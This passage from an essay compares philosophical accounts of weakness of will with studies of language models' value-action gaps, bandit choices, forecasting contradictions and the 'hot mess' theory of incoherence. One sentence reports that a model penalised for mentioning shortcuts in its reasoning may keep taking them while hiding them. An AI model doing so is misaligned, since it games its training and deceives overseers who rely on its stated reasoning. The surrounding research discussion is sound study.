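Some of the confusion arises because "its values" can mean what a system's makers said they wanted, what the system says it wants, or what drives its choices.

| Case | What the makers said | What the system says | What drives its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nanny, as Loosemore's critics imagine it | Make people happy | Anything that helps its plan | Maximising pleasure |
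| Joe, selling a box of 156 eggs as 160 | (He has no makers) | Honest dealing matters more than profit | Profit |
| Sam, with his wine | (He has no makers) | It would be best to abstain | The pleasure of drinking |
| A language model | The company's guidelines | Its answers when someone asks about its values | Whatever tendencies its training produced |

The Nanny isn't weak-willed, because it does what it judges best. Its choices conflict only with what its makers said. Joe's choices conflict with what he himself says, but if he never believed in honest dealing, he is a hypocrite rather than weak-willed. Sam means what he says. To tell Joe from Sam, we would need to know more than their words and this one choice, such as whether Joe is ever honest when it costs him money.

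We also can't infer a system's values directly from its behaviour. If a program designed to make paperclips crashes, it has followed its code exactly, but we wouldn't say that crashing was one of its goals. A system's revealed values are the ones that best explain its choices over many situations, and a good explanation must allow for mistakes. Hare made too little allowance for them, since he would infer from Sam's drinking that Sam thinks it best to drink.

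Training can change what a language model says without changing what it does. If training penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Language models are neural networks, so they are closer to Loosemore's swarm relaxation than to his logical machine. Even so, their choices don't always match the values they state. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested this with 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including loyalty, creativity and social power. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 scenarios, such as work in India or religion in the United States. For each value in each scenario, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, 14,784 actions in all.

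Seven models did two separate tasks. In one, a model rated how far it agreed with a value in a given scenario. In the other, it chose between the two actions. The researchers used eight wordings for each task, averaged the answers, and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree". This gave 7,392 pairs of answers for each model. Four of the models compare as follows:

| Model | Agreed with the value but chose against it | Disagreed with the value but chose in line with it | Share of pairs mismatched |
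|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

Of the seven models, GPT-4o's choices conflicted with its stated values least often and GPT-3.5 Turbo's most often. The type of conflict also differed greatly between models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent, it mostly professed a value and then chose against it, as an akratic person would. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never did this, and instead mostly rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

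Shen and colleagues call the gap substantial, which may seem surprising when more than 80% of the pairs matched. They rely mainly on a stricter measure called the F1 score. If B is the number of pairs in which a model rejected the value both times, and M is the number of mismatches, then

F1 = 2B / (2B + M).

The score ignores pairs in which the model accepted the value both times. The models accepted most values, so counting those pairs would make almost any model look consistent. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest, at 0.179. The researchers estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

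Some mismatches would occur even if a model's two answers were unrelated. GPT-4o-mini's score and its 1,144 mismatches imply that it rejected the value both times in about 740 pairs. Overall, it rejected about 20% of the values when it rated them and 16% when it chose an action. Unrelated answers with these rates would produce mismatches in about 29% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini had them in only 15.5%, so its ratings did predict its choices, though unreliably. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives about 22%, hardly more than the actual 19.2%. It chose the action that expressed the value about 97% of the time, almost regardless of its rating.

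Some mismatches may come from the actions themselves. When 27 people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% to be correct, so the dataset probably contains quite a few actions that don't fit their labels. Others fit only on an extreme reading of the value. In one example, a model agreed with loyalty in the context of American religion, then chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The attached explanation is that this action resists "blind allegiance", but plenty of loyal people would also do it.

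The models also had to choose between two actions, even if they would have chosen a third, and they only picked descriptions of actions rather than carrying them out. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 on scenarios set in the United States but 0.47 on those set in the Philippines, so a model whose stated values predict its choices fairly well in one setting may be less predictable in another.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

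A more direct test is to have a model work out which choice is best and then see whether it makes that choice. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a game in which a player presses coloured buttons to earn the highest total reward. Each button gives a different reward on average. The best button so far gives a reliable reward, but an untried button might give more.

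A well-known algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", handles this by giving each button a score. In one standard version, a button with an average reward of r after n presses, out of t presses in all, has the score

r + √(2 ln t / n).

The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player knows little about. Suppose red has paid an average of 0.6 over eight presses and blue an average of 0.4 over two. Red scores about 1.36 and blue about 1.92, so the algorithm presses blue. A button that the player has never pressed gets an unlimited bonus, so the algorithm tries every button at least once.

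The researchers had Google's Gemma 2 27B write out this algorithm, calculate the scores, and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. In 87% of cases, its calculation picked out the right button. But even when the calculation was right, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what the researchers call the greedy choice, which is the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.)

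The model could use information about the buttons once it had that information. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. When it chose for itself in games with ten buttons, it tried only six or seven with written reasoning, and only two or three without it.

Training also helped. When Schmied and colleagues rewarded the smallest version of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) for playing well, it tried more of the buttons. A bonus during training for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. When they instead trained it on games the algorithm had played, it did about as well as the algorithm.

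The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any. Gemma 2 was released in 2024 and is far weaker than the best current models, so its percentages are a poor guide to theirs. The result still shows that a system can reliably work out the right answer yet usually fail to act on it.

### Akrasia or a poor connection?

The mismatches that Shen and colleagues found don't meet Davidson's definition of akrasia. An akratic person does one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better. The models' answers about their values gave only a level of agreement with each one. Someone can value loyalty and still think, without any weakness of will, that they should criticise their friends in a particular case.

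Gemma comes closer, because it worked out which button to press and then pressed a different one. Its greedy choices even resemble Sam's in Mele's account, since the familiar button offers a reward now and the untried one offers only information that may lead to greater rewards later. But it isn't clear that Gemma judged the untried button to be best. It had instructions to calculate what the algorithm recommends, and it may have reported the result without endorsing it, much as Hare thought some people use "ought" to report what others think.

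Sam's judgement also influences his actions more than Gemma's calculations influenced its own. We believe him when he says it would be best to abstain partly because on other evenings he thinks so and does abstain. If he abstained on only one in five of the evenings when he said it would be best, which is about how often Gemma followed its correct calculations, his friends would begin to doubt that he meant it.

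We can explain Gemma's behaviour without supposing that anything tempted it. Its training probably taught it to carry out a known algorithm and, separately, to continue a record of button presses in a plausible way. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly seems to have learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. The smallest version of Gemma 2 supports this explanation, because it tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the record, even if that button gave poor rewards. In one test where the record repeated a single button, it pressed that button 96% of the time, which looks more like copying than a weakness for rewards. The larger version mostly lacked this habit, but its preference for familiar buttons may have a similarly simple cause.

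This separates machines from people less sharply than it might seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, Davidson later suggested that akrasia makes most sense if the mind has partly independent sub-systems. Sam's lapse might then also be a case of one part of a mind failing to control another. The difference between people and machines would be one of degree, and would depend on how often the agent acts on its judgement and whether it treats that judgement as its own.

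To help tell the two apart, researchers could show a model its calculation next to its choice and ask whether it would change the choice, as Sommer and Lombrozo did with people's answers about whales. A model that had only failed to connect its calculation to its choice would have no reason to press the wrong button again. If the model agreed that the other button was better, and usually acted on such judgements, but still pressed the wrong one again, it would be much more like Sam.

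## Language models tested for contradictions

Gemma's button presses contradicted its own calculations. A model's answers can also contradict one another directly, and researchers can detect these contradictions even when nobody knows the right answers. If intelligence leads to consistency, more capable models should contradict themselves less.

### Finding an error without the answer

Suppose someone asks a model how likely a party is to win the next election, and it answers 70%. In a separate conversation, they ask how likely the party is not to win, and it answers 45%. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. The second answer implies a 55% chance of winning, 15 points below the first, so at least one answer must be off by 7.5 points or more, whatever the right figure is.

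This consistency check doesn't show which answer is wrong, and passing it doesn't show that either is right, since a model that answered 50% to every question would pass.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing for contradictions to evaluate systems that are better than people at a task. People can't grade such a system's answers, but they can see when two of them contradict each other. A chess engine gave opposing assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, though a record can only improve or stay the same. An AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

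### A contradiction as a trader's profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules that any set of forecasts should obey. Five of them are:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then A is no more probable than B |
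| And | "A and B" is no more probable than A or than B |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) |

To compare violations of different rules, they calculated the profit a trader could guarantee against the forecaster, as in a Dutch book. In their imaginary market, a trader can move the probability of an event from p to a new value r. The trader then receives ln(r/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. If the amount is negative, the trader pays it. The trader does best against the election forecasts by lowering 70% to about 62.8% and 45% to about 37.2%.

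- If the party wins, the trader loses 10.8 cents on the first forecast and gains 13.3 cents on the second.
- If it doesn't win, the trader gains 21.5 cents on the first and loses 19.1 cents on the second.

Either way the profit is about 2.4 cents. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure, and forecasts of 50% and 60% would give roughly 1 cent. Because of the logarithms, the trader profits more from errors near 0 or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the right total by ten points, but they would give the trader nearly 6 cents.

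By this standard, the models of 2024 often contradicted themselves. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles. It failed the paraphrase check about as often and the consequence check less often, with failure rates of 27% and 18% on the latter.

The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Across forecasters, the trader's average profit had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The conditional check had the strongest correlations with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that did better on negation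 were, if anything, less accurate on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues add that part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

### Does forcing consistency help?

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's corrected ones. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. This may be because removing a contradiction can make an accurate forecast less accurate. In the election example, changing 70% and 45% to 62.8% and 37.2% removes the contradiction but makes the first forecast worse if 70% was right.

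Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used contradictions to improve the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the news. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its negation, and collected the forecaster's answers and reasoning. They then trained a smaller model to read these and revise the forecasts. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90%.

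Simply moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model that reconciled the forecasts without special training also removed every contradiction but made accuracy 4% worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from their own method, its gain dropped to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from reviewing the reasons for the conflicting forecasts. This supports Minsky's view that what matters is how a thinker handles a conflict once it arises.

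### The models of 2026

Recent models pass most simple consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on whether their forecasts respect implications and rule out incompatible outcomes. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never rated "A and B" more probable than A in English. But when their forecasts should have moved steadily in one direction as some factor increased, they moved the wrong way about 30% of the time.

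Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set seven models a harder test. In one of its problems, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless. From the track records, the Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

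0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked models for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared each model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was under 2 percentage points for the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On the scale Potash used for the main comparison, the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, was three to five times as large as theirs. Extra reasoning made no clear difference. The two best models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used nearly 17,000 and came third. Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors, so a contradiction is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong.

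More capable models aren't always more consistent, however. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 14 overlapping questions in separate conversations. The profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting contradictions in a model's answers ranged from about 0.2 to about 20 cents per dollar staked. More consistent models were usually more accurate. But the most consistent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, even though the test included much newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its advantage may be specific to questions about stocks.

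GPT-OSS-120B's consistency also depended on how the questions were asked. It contradicted itself more when the request included an irrelevant remark such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Its contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions at once. People answering questions about whales likewise contradicted themselves less when the order of the questions revealed how they were connected.

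More capable models generally contradict themselves less, but the best ones still do it in ways that are hard to predict from their other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect this. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and see no reason why an AI's strengths and weaknesses should follow the human pattern. On their view, an error that few people would make doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence.

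### Ranking ants, people and companies

Some researchers think that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He questions the fear that a superintelligence would relentlessly pursue one wrong goal, because people, the most intelligent creatures we know of, often undermine their own plans.

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had volunteers list 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, judging how well a single fixed goal would explain each one's behaviour and how far it was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He didn't tell any of them his theory. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machines), the more intelligent entities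 ranked as less coherent. Machines also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study, and it is weak evidence. The judges were few, had similar scientific training and knew him personally. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. As he points out, a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

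His question was also more about goals than beliefs. Someone torn between a career and a family may have no contradictory beliefs, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could still have several.

### The random share of error

Anthropic presents a later paper as a move from these opinions to measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

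error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100:

| A model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
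| 100 or 120, equally often | 110 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula for probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

The random share rose with the length of reasoning, partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. But it also rose within single questions. When Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts had a much larger random share and about the same accuracy. Allowing models more reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the random share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, possibly because the models had more chances to correct themselves.

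As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so the random share rose.

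Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The random share of error doesn't establish this on its own. If a larger model had a bias² of 10 instead of 60 and a variance of 20 instead of 40, its total error would be 30 instead of 100, but its random share would be 67% instead of 40%, even though it behaved less randomly than the smaller model. A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, adds that a model with almost no error could have a very high random share, while a rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent.

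The tests also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that systematic error could come to dominate where training rewards the wrong goal. The models they tested date from 2025, so the results are better evidence about how to measure such failures than about how today's models behave.

### Changing answers and contradictory ones

A model that answers 60% on one run and 50% on another to the same question has not necessarily contradicted itself, because contradictory beliefs have to be held at the same time. People also give different estimates on different days, and each estimate may fit everything else they think that day.

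A model can also contradict itself without varying its answers. If it gave the party a 70% chance of winning and a 45% chance of not winning on every run, the variance would be zero, but every run would contain the contradiction. In Andrews and Sarkar's main test, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical on all five runs, so averaging the runs did little to remove its contradictions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) likewise distinguishes agreement among repeated samples from coherence across related statements.

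Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate contradictions caused by wording from those that persist across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between their direct and implied answers. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers across wordings would remove much of the contradiction. Gemini's gaps varied just as much, but around values other than zero, so many of its contradictions would remain after averaging.

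### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some simple problems, no system can both treat different wordings alike and always be right. In one such problem, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. Using only the faster treatment is always best, so if a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the patient should use only the second, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split of the dose takes the same time.

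The difficulty comes from the many ways to describe a number. A question could give a rate as "1/2", as "0.5", or as a computer program that calculates it to any accuracy. If two such programs agree to a million decimal places, the rates may still differ at the next place. A system that always answers has to stop checking at some point.

In outline, someone with the system's code can exploit this by writing a question in which both rates come from a program that runs the system on that same question. The program calculates both rates as 1/2, more and more accurately, until the system answers. If the answer uses the first treatment at all, the program makes the first rate very slightly lower than the second, and otherwise it makes the second lower, so the answer is wrong either way. The trick resembles the statement X, which defeats any program that tries to give coherent probabilities. In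 the programming language MATLAB, the whole question needs to be only about 3,300 characters longer than the system's code, and the system also fails on infinitely many other questions.

A more limited system can avoid all these errors if it accepts only one wording of each problem. The paper's collection includes just one problem with a tie, so the system's makers could store an answer to its one accepted wording. For every other problem, the system could compare the rates until they differed. The paradox is that a system can be right about every problem in the collection, but not if it must also answer every equivalent wording.

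A system can handle all the wordings without error if it may say "I don't know". It receives a question and a time limit, and compares the rates until they differ or time runs out. If they differ, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise it says "I don't know". With enough time it will solve every problem except the tie. It needs the time limit because no program can recognise every wording of the tie and give up only on those.

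The paper uses "consistent reasoning" to mean giving correct answers to equivalent questions, which requires more than consistency. A system that always recommended the first treatment would give the same answer to every wording but often be wrong. The theorem therefore shows that a system that always answers will make mistakes, not that it will contradict itself. But in some cases, such as Rosser's theorem about arithmetic, a system can avoid contradictions only by declining to answer some questions.

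Anders Hansen, one of the paper's authors, draws a much stronger conclusion. In a talk announcement, Hansen (2026) said that AI will never surpass human intelligence without a mechanism that determines when it can be completely certain, and that no modern chatbot has one. An AI that must never be wrong does need something like this mechanism, but people are often wrong, and much of their intelligence consists in acting sensibly without certainty. A forecaster could avoid ever being wrong by saying "I don't know" about every election, but that would help no one, while a well-founded 70% estimate would.

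### Contradictory beliefs or contradictory answers?

A misprinted multiplication table contains contradictions but has no beliefs. Whether the same is true of a language model depends partly on what a belief is. According to interpretationists, a system has a belief if we can predict its behavior well enough by supposing that it is rational and has that belief.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models for contradictions using 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment turned out. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets. They then used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, and tried to predict the other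 answers from that number.

This worked well for the most capable models. When a model had answered two cases differently, the inferred number put them in the right order, usually with about 80 to 95% accuracy. Predictions were worse for weaker models, whose decisions also depended more on whether the choice looked like a bet. Asking the best models directly for a probability captured over 90% of the inferred number's predictive value. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, similarly found that larger models answer related questions consistently more often, and takes this as support for crediting them with beliefs.

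Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Andrews and Sarkar also leave that question open, since they treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs.

The sceptic can add that different ways of measuring a supposed belief give different results. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the sum of the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B gave to a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.122 when the model stated them in words, but by 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from the first token of its answer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated probabilities from models' internal activity and found that at most about 0.2% of the cases it tested were exactly coherent. However, a person's degrees of belief would hardly ever meet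 such a strict standard either.

Even if language models have beliefs, it is unclear whether those beliefs belong to the underlying model or to a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If beliefs belong to the underlying model, conflicting forecasts from two runs make it inconsistent. If they belong to a single run, the two runs are like two people who disagree, and both runs may still be consistent.

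On the interpretationist view, beliefs can contradict each other only up to a point. If a model's forecast for the election fell from 70% to 10% whenever someone mentioned a phone battery, no single number would predict its answers, and we would have no reason to credit it with a belief about the election. Cherniak argued that the same limit applies to people. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions about stocks were mostly small and stable, and they nearly vanished when all the questions were in one prompt. An interpretationist could say that the model's beliefs were in separate fragments, like Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. A sceptic would say that the longer prompt merely produced a more consistent list of numbers.
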